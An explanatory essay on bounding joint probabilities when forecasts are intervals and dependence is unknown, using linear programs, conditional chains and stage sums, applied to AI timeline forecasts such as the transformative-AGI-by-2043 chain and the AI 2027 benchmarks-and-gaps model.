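Ferson and Kreinovich give an example in which the order of calculation makes the interval too wide. They want the range of $AB+C$, where $A$ is in [2, 4], $B$ is in [4, 7], $C$ is in [3, 9], and $C$ is high exactly when $A$ is low. The correct range is [17, 31]. A program that multiplies $A$ by $B$ first keeps only the product, so it can't use the link between $A$ and $C$ when it adds $C$, and it gets [11, 37]. A forecaster who combines milestones two at a time can lose a link in the same way, but can avoid this by working on all the outcomes at once.

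### Natural extension as a linear program

Label the four cells of the two-by-two table $x_{11}$ (both arrive), $x_{10}$ (only A), $x_{01}$ (only B) and $x_{00}$ (neither). Her judgements limit various sums of these cells. To find the joint interval, a computer looks for the smallest and the largest $x_{11}$ that satisfy all the limits:

$$\begin{aligned}
&x_{11}+x_{10}+x_{01}+x_{00}=1,\qquad \text{every cell}\ge 0,\\
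&0.5\le x_{11}+x_{10}\le 0.8,\\
&0.3\le x_{11}+x_{01}\le 0.7.
\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear program, a problem of minimizing or maximizing a sum subject to limits on other sums. The answer is the natural extension of her judgements, meaning the full range of joint probabilities consistent with them. Here it is [0, 0.70], the same as the Fréchet bounds. Theodore Hailperin introduced this method in 1965, and it works for any logical combination of any number of events.

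The program's advantage is that she can add her other beliefs to it. For example, she may have no opinion about correlations but think that one milestone is unlikely to arrive without the other. If she gives the event that exactly one arrives a probability of at most 0.3, she adds the constraint $x_{10}+x_{01}\le 0.3$, and the program returns a joint interval of [0.25, 0.70].

She can check the new floor by thinking about bets. She is willing to buy a ticket on A for 0.5 and one on B for 0.3, and to sell a ticket on "exactly one" for 0.3. Together the three deals cost her 0.5. If exactly one milestone arrives, she collects 1 and owes 1. If neither arrives, she collects nothing and owes nothing, and if both arrive, she collects 2. In effect, she has bought two tickets on "both" at 0.25 each. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding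 sure loss*, define natural extension in this second way, as the highest price a person's accepted bets already commit her to paying. The two definitions always give the same number.

Some judgements don't fit into a linear program, because each constraint must apply to a sum of cells with fixed weights. Positive dependence compares $x_{11}$ with the product of two totals, which are unknown when the probabilities are intervals. She can often use a linear constraint instead. For example, the judgement that B still has a probability of at least 0.3 if A arrives becomes $x_{11}\ge 0.3(x_{11}+x_{10})$, which by itself raises the lower bound on $x_{11}$ to 0.15.

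### Judgements that contradict each other

Suppose she now adds that the probability of both milestones happening is at most 0.2. This conflicts with her other judgements, although it looks consistent with her original intervals. Those other judgements commit her to buying a ticket on both milestones at 0.25, while the new one commits her to selling the same ticket at 0.2. A trader could buy the ticket from her at 0.2 and sell it back at 0.25, gaining 0.05 each time whatever happens to A and B.

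The linear program detects this because no set of cell probabilities meets all the limits. Nakharutai and colleagues prove that a person's bets expose her to a sure loss if and only if no probability distribution satisfies them all. So before computing any bounds, the program can search for a single acceptable distribution. This step is important because, according to *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019), the natural extension is finite only if the judgements avoid sure loss. Otherwise they would commit her to paying any price for any ticket.

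The program can show how far each judgement would have to move to restore consistency, but the forecaster has to choose which one to change. She could raise the ceiling on "both" from 0.2 to 0.25, raise the ceiling on "exactly one" from 0.3 to 0.4, or lower her floor for A from 0.5 to 0.4.

A milder fault is a bound that is consistent with the others but looser than they imply. When A implies B, her floor of 0.3 for B is too low, because B is at least as likely as A, and her floor for A is 0.5. Theorists say that such bounds avoid sure loss but aren't coherent. Running the program once for each milestone, with that milestone's probability as the target, corrects them.

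Contradictions get harder to spot as milestones are added. Suppose a forecaster gives milestones A, B and C a probability of 0.5 each. She thinks A and B will both arrive with probability 0.45, and B and C likewise, but A and C with probability only 0.10. Any two of these joint probabilities are compatible, but all three together are not. A arrives without B with probability 0.05, and B without C with probability 0.05, so A arrives without C with probability at most 0.10. A and C must therefore both arrive with probability at least 0.40. People who judge pairs one at a time could easily make this mistake.

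### The cost of adding milestones

The linear program needs one unknown for every combination of outcomes, and each extra milestone doubles that number. Ten milestones have 1,024 combinations, twenty have more than a million and thirty have more than a billion. Better software helps only a little. Nakharutai and colleagues compared three standard methods for the consistency check and found no tangible difference on small problems. On large ones, their improved version of one method was at least three times faster than the others. But if the running time grows in proportion to the number of combinations, a threefold speedup leaves time for only one or two more milestones.

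There is probably no general way around this. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one. Computer scientists had already shown that checking whether a list of probabilities for single events and pairs of events is consistent is NP-hard. That left open whether the bounds might be easy to compute when the probabilities are known to be consistent, for instance because they all come from one set of real data.

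Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra's *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (2026) shows that it is NP-hard to find either the lowest or the highest probability that at least one event occurs, given consistent probabilities for some of the ways in which the events can coincide. This holds even when the given probabilities cover only single events and pairs. The proof for the lowest probability gives each of $n$ events a probability of $1/n$ and forbids certain pairs from occurring together. The lowest probability that at least one event occurs then comes from packing compatible events into as few outcomes as possible. This is a version of the problem of coloring a map so that neighbors differ, and it was already known to be NP-hard.

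The result also applies to conjunctions, because all the milestones arrive unless at least one fails. A forecaster who knows two milestones' separate probabilities and the chance that both arrive can calculate the chance that both fail. So a fast general method for finding the joint interval would also solve the problem that Kaski and colleagues studied.

Most forecasters need not worry about this, because the full program can easily be solved for ten or twelve milestones. Ramachandra and Natarajan solved it for twelve events as an illustration, and their example suggests that quick approximations can be good. They assumed that every pair of events was independent, with individual probabilities ranging from 0.07 to 0.97. The full program gave a maximum probability of 0.069 that at least ten events would occur, and the best of their quick formulas gave 0.071. The gap was larger for "at least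 six", where the figures were 0.893 and 0.925. Adler, Karp and Ross (2025) offer further bounds on "at least $r$ events occur" that use the probabilities of events occurring together in groups up to a certain size.

*Improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on d-copulas and applications in model-free finance* (Lux and Papapantoleon, 2016) bounds the price of an option on several assets using partial information about how the assets move together, such as correlations or the market prices of other contracts. These bounds aren't always the tightest possible, but they are still useful because they are significantly narrower than those from the separate assets alone.

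Using the structure of the problem saves more work than approximating. The common-factor model needs only two products, one for fast progress and one for slow, however many milestones there are. If the forecaster treats all the milestones alike in her judgements, she can replace the list of combinations with a count of how many arrive, which cuts the unknowns for thirty milestones from over a billion to 31. Ferson and colleagues observe that dependence is often an issue for only a few components, and they advise rearranging the calculation to group the related ones. With twelve milestones in three unrelated groups of four, the forecaster would solve three programs with 16 unknowns each and multiply the results, instead of solving one program with 4,096.

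## Do conditional forecasts remove the need to assume independence?

Instead of judging how strongly A and B are related, the forecaster can estimate how likely B would be if A arrived. Write this conditional probability as $P(B\mid A)$. The chain rule then gives the chance of both:

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A).$$

This holds no matter how the two milestones are related, because the conditional probability reflects any connection between them. Independence is the special case in which $P(B\mid A)$ equals $P(B)$.

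The rule works for intervals too. Suppose she thinks that B would have a probability in [0.6, 0.9] if A arrived. Multiplying the lower bounds and the upper bounds gives

$$[0.5\times 0.6,\;0.8\times 0.9]=[0.30,\;0.72].$$

She also gave B a probability of at most 0.70. A and B together can't be more likely than B alone, so the ceiling drops to 0.70. The floor stays at 0.30 because a committee member could still give A a probability of 0.5, give B 0.6 if A arrives, and think B will never arrive without A. B's overall probability would then be 0.30, which her interval for B allows.

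The joint interval is now [0.30, 0.70], compared with [0, 0.70] under unknown dependence and [0.15, 0.70] when she knew only that the dependence was positive. She no longer has to assume positive dependence. One distribution that fits her intervals gives A a probability of 0.5, and B a probability of 0.6 if A arrives and 0.8 if it doesn't. B's overall probability is then 0.7, so A's arrival makes B less likely.

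### Marginal extension

Walley's general version of this calculation is called marginal extension, and it works backward. For any bet on A and B, the forecaster first finds her lower price for the bet in each of two cases, one where A has arrived and one where it has failed. She then treats those two prices as the payoffs of a bet on A alone and finds her lower price for that. In the notation of Miranda and Zaffalon (2016), in *Conformity and independence with coherent lower previsions*, lightly adapted,

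$$\underline{P}(f)=\underline{P}_1\big(\underline{P}(f\mid X_1)\big),$$

where $f$ is the bet, $X_1$ is the outcome of A, and $\underline{P}_1$ gives her lower prices for bets on A alone.

For most bets she also needs an interval for the probability of B if A fails. Suppose that interval is [0.1, 0.3] and she wants the probability that exactly one milestone arrives. If A arrives, B fails with a probability in [0.1, 0.4], and if A fails, B arrives with a probability in [0.1, 0.3]. The lower bound is therefore 0.1 whatever the probability of A. The upper bound is $0.8\times 0.4+0.2\times 0.3=0.38$, reached when A has probability 0.8.

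The same method gives [0.35, 0.78] for B alone. Her direct forecast was [0.3, 0.7], so she can keep the overlap, [0.35, 0.70]. The upper bound on the probability of reaching both milestones also falls, from 0.70 to 0.68, because at least 0.02 of B's probability must now fall in futures where A is not reached. The linear program from the previous section can make all these corrections at once.

*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) defines marginal extension as the least-committal joint model that fits the intervals it starts from. In committee terms, as De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, explain, it pairs every allowed probability for A with every allowed conditional probability for B and takes the lowest result. Miranda and De Cooman extended Walley's theorem from two models to any finite number in 2007, according to *Conservative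 Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014). So if $[L_i,U_i]$ is the interval for step $i$ given that all the earlier steps have happened, the joint interval for $n$ steps is

$$\Big[\,L_1L_2\cdots L_n,\;\;U_1U_2\cdots U_n\Big].$$

With intervals, unlike exact probabilities, the joint forecast can depend on which milestone the calculation starts from, so it may be worth asking the question both ways. If she thinks A would have a probability in [0.8, 0.95] once B had arrived, starting from B gives a joint interval of [0.24, 0.665]. Starting from A gave a floor of 0.30. The joint probability must lie in both intervals, so the combined interval is [0.30, 0.665].

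Working backward can also lose information. In the earlier example of a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, the probability of a match before either toss is exactly 1/2, but marginal extension from the conditional intervals gives [0, 1]. A forecaster with a direct opinion about a joint outcome should therefore keep it alongside the conditional forecasts.

Miranda and Zaffalon study the related question of whether the conditional intervals used to build a joint model can be recovered from it. If her interval for A were [0, 0.8], the joint interval would be [0, 0.72]. Under their updating rule, computing B given A from that joint model would return [0, 1] instead of [0.6, 0.9], because the lower probability of A is zero. She would need to keep her original conditional forecast, since she couldn't recover it from the joint model.

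### Ten steps to transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is probably the best-known use of a long conditional chain in AI forecasting. It was written for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI, and stress that it is much harder to achieve than a superhuman system that is expensive, or a cheap one with uneven abilities.

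They split the forecast into ten steps and estimated the probability of each happening by 2043, given that the earlier steps had happened. Their estimates are single numbers, so the intervals in the table are only an illustration, made by halving and doubling the odds at each step. For example, a probability of 60% is odds of 3 to 2. Halving the odds gives 3 to 4, or 43%, and doubling them gives 3 to 1, or 75%.

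| Step | Their estimate | Odds halved to odds doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 43–75% |
| Someone invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 25–57% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 9–28% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% | 43–75% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 30–63% |
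| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 54–82% |
| AI-caused delay doesn't derail it | 90% | 82–95% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 54–82% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 82–95% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 90–97% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **0.02–3.3%** |

The upper end of the joint interval is about 160 times the lower end. A forecaster could therefore agree with every estimate to within a factor of two in the odds and still put the joint chance anywhere from one in nearly five thousand to one in thirty.

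Small increases in the paper's ten estimates would overturn the claim in its title that transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely. Raising the odds at every step by 31% is enough to bring the product to 1%. This would change 60% to 66%, 40% to 47% and 46% to 53%, with no step rising by more than seven points. Few people could claim to estimate such probabilities to within seven points. Reaching 10% would mean more than tripling the odds at every step, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that a figure above 10% would require probabilities that seem unreasonably high. Their broader conclusion that transformative AGI by 2043 is unlikely is therefore more robust than the claim that it is below 1%, provided that the conditional estimates are roughly right.

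Most of the reduction comes from the first five steps, whose probabilities multiply to about 1.1%. Ruling out all five kinds of derailment would still leave the forecast close to 1%.

### Are the estimates really conditional?

One reader of the paper objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that you can only multiply probabilities if they are independent. Cheaper AGI and the mass production of chips, for example, seem strongly correlated, so the chance of both should be higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that AI progress, running costs and manufacturing are "massively correlated", but replied that their estimates already allow for this, and that their unconditional forecast for chip production would be far lower than 46%.

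This reply answers the objection as stated, because the chain rule doesn't require independence. An unconditional forecast of, say, 10% for chip production would be compatible with a conditional forecast of 46%. But it matters that the estimates are conditional. If the same ten numbers were unconditional and nobody knew how the steps were related, the joint interval would be [0, 16%], where 16% is the probability of the least likely step.

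The paper also allows for dependence within the chip-and-power step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 51% chance of enough wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) and a 57% chance of enough power. Multiplying these would give 29%, but they treated the two needs as linked and arrived at 46%. That is close to the Fréchet upper bound of 51% and implies about a 90% chance of enough power given enough wafers.

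In contrast, they estimated the 16% for running costs with a grid, multiplying the separate probabilities of two uncertain quantities. This assumes the two quantities are independent, even though the estimate is conditional on the earlier steps. A chain of conditional forecasts removes the need to assume independence between steps, but a forecaster can still assume it within a step.

Whether 46% is high enough remains in dispute. By the paper's estimates, the first four steps have only a 2.3% chance of all happening. If they did, companies would have cheap robots and AGI that learned faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour to run. Companies would then have an enormous incentive to build chip factories and power plants, and the robots might help build them.

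Allyn-Feuer and Sanders respond to this kind of argument in comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum version of their paper. They argue that if training the first AGI requires a huge amount of computing power, that AGI can't have helped build the computers it was trained on. Their forecast can therefore condition only on its predecessors, such as better narrow AI or an expensive human-level system. They don't expect construction to speed up dramatically, based on experience with such systems.

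The conditional probability depends partly on when step 1 happens. "Step 1 happens by 2043" is true whether the algorithms are invented in 2028 or 2042, but algorithms invented in 2042 would do little to increase chip production by 2043, because chip factories take years to build. Suppose chip production had a 0.7 chance of growing enough if the algorithms came early and a 0.2 chance if they came late, with the two cases equally likely. The conditional probability would be 0.45, close to the paper's 46%, but a reader who expected the algorithms to come early would have good reason to prefer a figure near 0.7.

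In another comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a reader asked exactly what the 60% for algorithms covered. The argument for that figure drew on the many ways complicated projects go wrong in practice, but later steps lowered the total again because the algorithms might not work in a realistic amount of time. If the 60% already excludes algorithms that learn too slowly, the second step is nearly certain once the first has happened. Replacing the second step's 40% with 100% would raise the joint probability from 0.4% to 1.0%. The chain rule prevents this double counting only if each step is precisely defined.

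### What has happened since 2023

Since the paper came out, progress has accelerated, starting in 2024, and most of Cotra's easier milestones for 2026 have arrived early. These are reasons to raise the paper's 60% for its first step, algorithms. They matter less for the 40% for learning, since a system can do very well on tests and still need far more practice than a person to learn a new job.

Benchmark scores provide little evidence about cheap robots or how quickly anyone can build a power plant. The unexpectedly high revenue of AI companies in 2025 makes it easier to pay for chips and electricity, which is modest evidence for the fifth step. The training pauses of 2026 are evidence that developers sometimes stop, but a pause derails transformative AGI in the paper's sense only if it delays its arrival past 2043.

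The chance of avoiding a derailing war also rises as time passes without one, though only slightly so far. If the 30% risk were spread evenly over twenty years, three years without such a war would raise that chance from 70% to about 74%.

A reader can use news that a step has succeeded to check whether the estimates were truly conditional. If the first step became certain and nothing else changed, the paper's joint probability would rise from 0.4% to 0.67%. It would be 1.7% after the first two steps, 10% after three and 38% after five. The estimates for the later steps wouldn't change, because they already assumed that the earlier ones had succeeded. Someone who would raise her estimate for chips on learning only that the algorithms existed hadn't fully conditioned on them.

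In practice, it is hard to tell whether the first step has happened, because nobody knows whether existing algorithms would be sufficient with enough computing power. De Cooman and Zaffalon analyze a similar problem, in which the result of a medical test is missing. If the doctor doesn't know why it is missing, the probability of disease could be anywhere in [0, 1], even if the test is perfectly accurate, because it may be that only positive results go missing, or only negative ones. Similarly, a company's silence about a step isn't evidence that the step has failed unless one knows when the company would have announced it.

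### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks estimates of this form tend to be much too low, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. In one of his examples, from 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Silver put Trump's chance at about 2%, which is roughly what six stages at 50% each give, but Trump won the nomination.

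Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes the three main parts of Yudkowsky's diagnosis. First, people multiply absolute probabilities when they should multiply conditional ones, and even those who know this don't update far enough when they only imagine the earlier stages succeeding. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages.

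Yudkowsky suspects that Silver made the first mistake. If Trump had already been winning for several months, he would be a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in 2015. If his chances at the six stages had instead been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the product would have been 14%.

One nomination can't show that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky also chose this example because the forecast failed. A fair test would need many forecasts of this kind, including those that gave a low probability to events that didn't happen.

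Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, and said so in a footnote. He also considered physical revival as an alternative to scanning the brain, and gave it a less than 0.1% chance. He admits that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to 75%, which he later corrected. He also accepts that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully account for them, and sees this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

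The chain rule itself is valid, so breaking an event into stages can't make the answer too low unless some of the inputs are wrong. Kaufman points out that businesses use the same method to predict what share of visitors to a website will end up buying something, and that it works fairly well. But a business can measure its conditional rates directly, by counting how many of the visitors who reached one page went on to the next. Nobody has a record of worlds that reached the fourth step toward transformative AGI. (Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI has the same limitation.)

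### Which of these errors do intervals fix?

Expressing forecasts as intervals does not by itself correct weak conditioning. The previous section's common-factor example, in which five milestones depend on whether progress is fast or slow, shows how much a forecaster may have to update.

| Milestone | Interval on its own | Interval once all earlier ones have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.54, 0.72] | [0.54, 0.72] |
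| 2 | [0.54, 0.72] | [0.70, 0.83] |
| 3 | [0.54, 0.72] | [0.81, 0.87] |
| 4 | [0.54, 0.72] | [0.87, 0.89] |
| 5 | [0.54, 0.72] | [0.89, 0.90] |

Multiplying the last column gives the correct joint interval, [0.24, 0.41]. By the fifth milestone, the conditional interval is well above the original one, because four arrivals in a row make it almost certain that progress is fast. Someone who used conditional forecasts throughout, but moved only halfway from the original interval to the correct one at each step, would get [0.11, 0.29], which is much too low.

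A similar shift can happen when the uncertain factor is which expert to believe. Suppose a reader gives 95% weight to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's view and 5% to a more optimistic view on which every step has a 90% chance. On the optimistic view, the probability that all ten steps succeed is about 35%, so the reader's joint probability is 2.1%, over five times the paper's figure. If the steps succeeded one after another, the reader would quickly come to trust the optimistic view. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could answer that their estimates already give such views their due weight, but it is hard to work out that weight in one's head for the tenth step of a chain.

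Intervals make it easier to correct for a reluctance to give extreme probabilities, but only if the forecaster is willing to use the whole scale. Suppose each of ten steps has a conditional probability of 0.98, so the chance of all ten is about 0.82. A cautious forecaster who gives [0.7, 0.9] for each step gets a joint interval of [0.03, 0.35], which is far below 0.82. If she gives [0.7, 0.99] instead, she gets [0.03, 0.90], which contains 0.82 but is a much weaker argument against expecting all ten steps to happen. However, a person who hesitates to give 0.98 as a single number may also hesitate to use it as an upper bound.

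Estimating a group of steps directly also helps. The paper's probabilities of avoiding each of the five derailments multiply to 38%, which implies a 62% chance that something derails progress. A forecaster asked about this in a single question might put the chance of avoiding derailment in [50%, 80%], which rules out 38%. She would then have to decide which answer to revise. Keeping the direct answer and the paper's estimates for the first five steps would give a joint interval of about [0.5%, 0.8%].

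Long lists can also push an estimate up, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If someone lists ten independent ways something could happen and gives each a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 89%. The derailment steps have the same effect when read as a list of ways to fail. Adding a sixth threat at 10% would raise the chance of derailment from 62% to 66%, even if the other five already covered it.

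Omitted routes are a separate problem, because the joint interval covers only the listed steps. The paper's high bar for transformative AGI rules out some alternatives. Software that did all office work but couldn't repair a roof wouldn't qualify, so the robot step is hard to avoid. Other steps are less clearly necessary. A war might delay progress for five years without preventing transformative AGI by 2043, and an AI that learned slowly might still be good enough if developers could train it once and copy it.

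To allow for this, the forecaster can add an interval for the probability of reaching the outcome in some other way if the listed chain fails. If that interval is 0 to 5%, the illustrative interval of 0.02% to 3.3% widens to 0.02% to about 8%, and undescribed routes account for more than half of the new upper bound.

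## How are date ranges for several milestones combined?

Every chain in the previous section had a single deadline, but many forecasters give dates for several probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gives A a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2029 and an 80% chance by the end of 2032. She gives B a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2029 and 70% by the end of 2033. Statisticians call such dates quantiles, and the 50% date is the median.

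She gave no probabilities for the end of 2030, but her quantiles limit what they can be. The chance that a milestone has arrived can't fall as time passes, so at the end of 2030 it must be between 0.5 and 0.8 for A and between 0.3 and 0.7 for B, which are the intervals in the running example.

Repeating this for every date gives each milestone a p-box. The lower curve is at the last quantile whose date has passed and the upper curve is at the next one, so both rise in steps. After 2032, A's lower curve stays at 0.8 because she hasn't ruled out that A will never arrive.

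A p-box for a positive quantity can be built from its mean alone, without quantiles. Ferson and colleagues credit Markov with finding the bounds for this case in 1886. If a forecaster knew only that the mean wait for A is five years, the chance of waiting 20 years or more could be at most 5/20, or 25%.

### The date of the last milestone

The chance that the later of the two dates falls by the end of a given year is the chance that both A and B have arrived by then. The Fréchet bounds limit this chance for each year.

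| By the end of | A | B | Both, unknown dependence | Both, independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.2 | 0.1 | [0, 0.10] | 0.02 |
| 2028 | [0.2, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.3] | [0, 0.30] | [0.02, 0.15] |
| 2029 | 0.5 | 0.3 | [0, 0.30] | 0.15 |
| 2030 | [0.5, 0.8] | [0.3, 0.7] | [0, 0.70] | [0.15, 0.56] |
| 2032 | 0.8 | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.10, 0.70] | [0.24, 0.56] |
| 2033 | [0.8, 1] | 0.7 | [0.50, 0.70] | [0.56, 0.70] |

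The table also limits the median date for both milestones. The chance that both have happened is at most 0.30 at the end of 2029 and at least 0.50 at the end of 2033, so the median falls from 2030 to 2033. Assuming independence doesn't narrow this range. More quantiles would, since she has said so little about the years between 2029 and 2033.

If milestones A and B each have a median of 2030, the chance of reaching both by 2030 is between 0 and 0.5, and it is 0.25 if they are independent. The median date for reaching both is 2030 only if that chance is 0.5, and otherwise it is later. A common mistake is to assume that the pair has the same median as each milestone.

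How much later depends on the rest of the distribution. Suppose $n$ milestones all have the same distribution of dates. If they are independent, the chance that all have arrived reaches 50% when each has a probability of $0.5^{1/n}$ of having arrived. If their dependence is unknown, this could take until each has a probability of $1-0.5/n$. For two milestones, these are the 71st and 75th percentiles, and for five they are the 87th and 90th. So if five milestones each have a median of 2030 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2045, the median date for all five could be anywhere from 2030 to 2045.

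### Will both date ranges hold?

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% date range for each of two milestones, 2028 to 2035 for A and 2030 to 2040 for B. Each range has a 20% chance of missing. The probability that both ranges hold is 80% if the misses always coincide, 64% if they are independent, and 60% if they never coincide, because the chances of missing then add up to 40%.

Two ranges can miss at the same time in opposite directions. If A came before its range in exactly the futures where B came after its range, both ranges would still hold 80% of the time. So we can't tell from how often a forecaster's ranges all hold whether her milestones tend to speed up together.

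Five 80% ranges have a 33% chance of all holding if they are independent, but the chance could be as low as zero if their dependence is unknown. To be sure of 80% joint coverage whatever the dependence, a forecaster would need a 90% range for each of two milestones or a 98% range for each of ten. Few people can judge the outer 1% at each end of a date range, so this guarantee may be less reliable than it seems.

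The probability for the date of the last milestone has to be calculated separately, because that date can fall inside a range even when one of the two forecasts has missed. Suppose that each range leaves a 10% chance that its milestone arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later. The chance that both milestones arrive before 2030 is at most 10%, because B has a 10% chance of arriving that early. The chance that at least one arrives after 2040 or not at all is between 10% and 20%. The last milestone therefore has a 70% to 90% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2040.

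### One system that passes every test

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has a question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive. To count, a single system must pass several tests. In late July 2026, the site listed a combined forecast of 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that forecasts based on Metaculus's criteria for "weak" and "strong" general AI have moved from 50 years away to five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics.

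Forecasting each test separately and taking the latest date estimates when every test will have been passed, possibly by different systems. It may take longer for a single system to pass them all. Suppose one company's system passes test 1 in 2027 and test 2 in 2031, and a competitor's passes test 2 in 2028 and test 1 in 2032. Some system has passed each test by 2028, but no single system has passed both until 2031.

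Write $T_{s,j}$ for the date when system $s$ passes test $j$. Then

$$\max_j\,\min_s T_{s,j}\;\le\;\min_s\,\max_j T_{s,j}.$$

The left side is the date by which every test has been passed, possibly by different systems, and the right side is the date by which a single system has passed them all. The right side can never be earlier than the left, because once one system has passed all the tests, each test has been passed by at least one system.

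The Fréchet lower bound doesn't hold when a single system must pass every test. Suppose there are four tests, and for each one there is a 0.95 chance that some system passes it by the deadline. The chance that all four are passed is then at least 0.80, whatever the dependence between them. But a different specialist system might pass each test, so the chance that a single system passes all four could be zero. The upper bound of 0.95 still applies.

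The forecaster can fill the gap with a conditional forecast. If she thinks that, once each of the four tests has been passed by some system, there is a 0.7 to 0.95 chance that one system has passed them all by the deadline, the joint interval is about [0.56, 0.90]. Claude and Gemini models specialize, which is a reason to keep that conditional forecast below 1. But a new general-purpose model often keeps most of its predecessors' abilities, so I expect the gap to be shorter for tests of similar skills than for a mixture such as mathematics and robotics.

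### When one stage follows another

When milestones come in sequence, the wait for the last one is the sum of the durations of the stages. According to Ferson and colleagues, Kolmogorov posed the problem of bounding such a sum when one knows the distribution of each part but not how the parts depend on each other.

Let $F$ and $G$ be the cumulative distributions of two stages $X$ and $Y$. Split a total time $t$ into an allowance $x$ for the first stage and $t-x$ for the second. If both stages keep to their allowances, the total is at most $t$. If both overrun, the total is more than $t$. So for every split,

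$$F(x)+G(t-x)-1\;\le\;P(X+Y\le t)\;\le\;F(x)+G(t-x),$$

and the forecaster can try many splits and keep the tightest bounds.

The median lengths of two consecutive stages do little to constrain their total length. If each stage has a median of two years, the chance that the total is at most four years can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose either stage is equally likely to be the shorter one. The chance is 1 if the shorter stage always takes one year and the longer takes three, and 0 if the shorter always takes one year and the longer takes ten. By contrast, if two milestones have the same median date, the chance that both are reached by then is at most 0.5.

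People often add up the low ends of the ranges and then the high ends. If each of two stages has an 80% range of one to five years, this gives two to ten years for the total. That is an 80% range if the stages are perfectly dependent, so that one is long exactly when the other is. If the dependence is unknown, the range is only guaranteed to have at least 60% coverage.

Under perfect dependence, the median total also equals the sum of the stages' medians, which isn't necessarily true otherwise. Suppose each of three stages takes one year with probability 0.3, two years with probability 0.4 and nine years with probability 0.3. The median total is six years under perfect dependence but 12 under independence, because there is then a 66% chance that at least one stage takes nine years. Independence also lowers the 90th percentile from 27 years to 20, because all three stages are unlikely to take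 nine years.

Dependence between two stages doesn't affect the p-box for their total if the forecaster knows only hard limits for one of them. For example, if the second stage must take between one and four years, however long the first took, the p-box is bounded by the first stage's curve shifted by one year and by four. Ferson and colleagues list this among the surprising results of their work.

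### The gaps in *AI 2027*

In *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used a sum of stages to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Their preferred model, called benchmarks and gaps, starts with the date when AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, the machine learning research test from the 2025 survey, and adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between that test and the real job.

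Each gap ends in a milestone that is strictly harder than the one before. The system must first handle software projects that take a person about a month, then do the same in much larger codebases, then do it without ready-made tests, and so on. A gap is therefore only the additional time needed after the previous milestone. If developers work on two skills at once and finish one after three years and the other after four, the second gap is one year. This is why Lifland could estimate a median of only 1.4 months for the gap that ends in handling several projects at once.

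The table gives his estimates and those of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland, median and 80% range | FutureSearch, median and 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 (2–144) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Complex codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 (0.8–45) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
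| Specialized skills | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Everything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| **Sum of each figure** | **42.5 (6.3–295)** | **74.6 (13.5–244.7)** |

The last row would give the correct median and 80% range only if the gap lengths were perfectly dependent. Lifland and Jurkovic instead ran a simulation that draws a length for each gap. They assumed the lengths were positively correlated, because the difficulties of the different capabilities are probably related, and set the correlation at 0.7.

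That figure is the correlation between values the simulation draws from a normal distribution. The simulation converts each value to a percentile and looks up the gap's length at that percentile. The ordinary correlation between the lengths in months is weaker because the lengths have very long upper tails. It is about 0.44 for Lifland's gaps for feedback and for cost and speed.

The assumed correlation between gaps matters most for early arrival, which requires many short gaps at once. Six of the seven gaps have lognormal distributions, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. If these six were independent, the chance of all of them being shorter than their medians would be 1.6%. With the correlation of 0.7, it is about 22%, and under perfect dependence it would be 50%.

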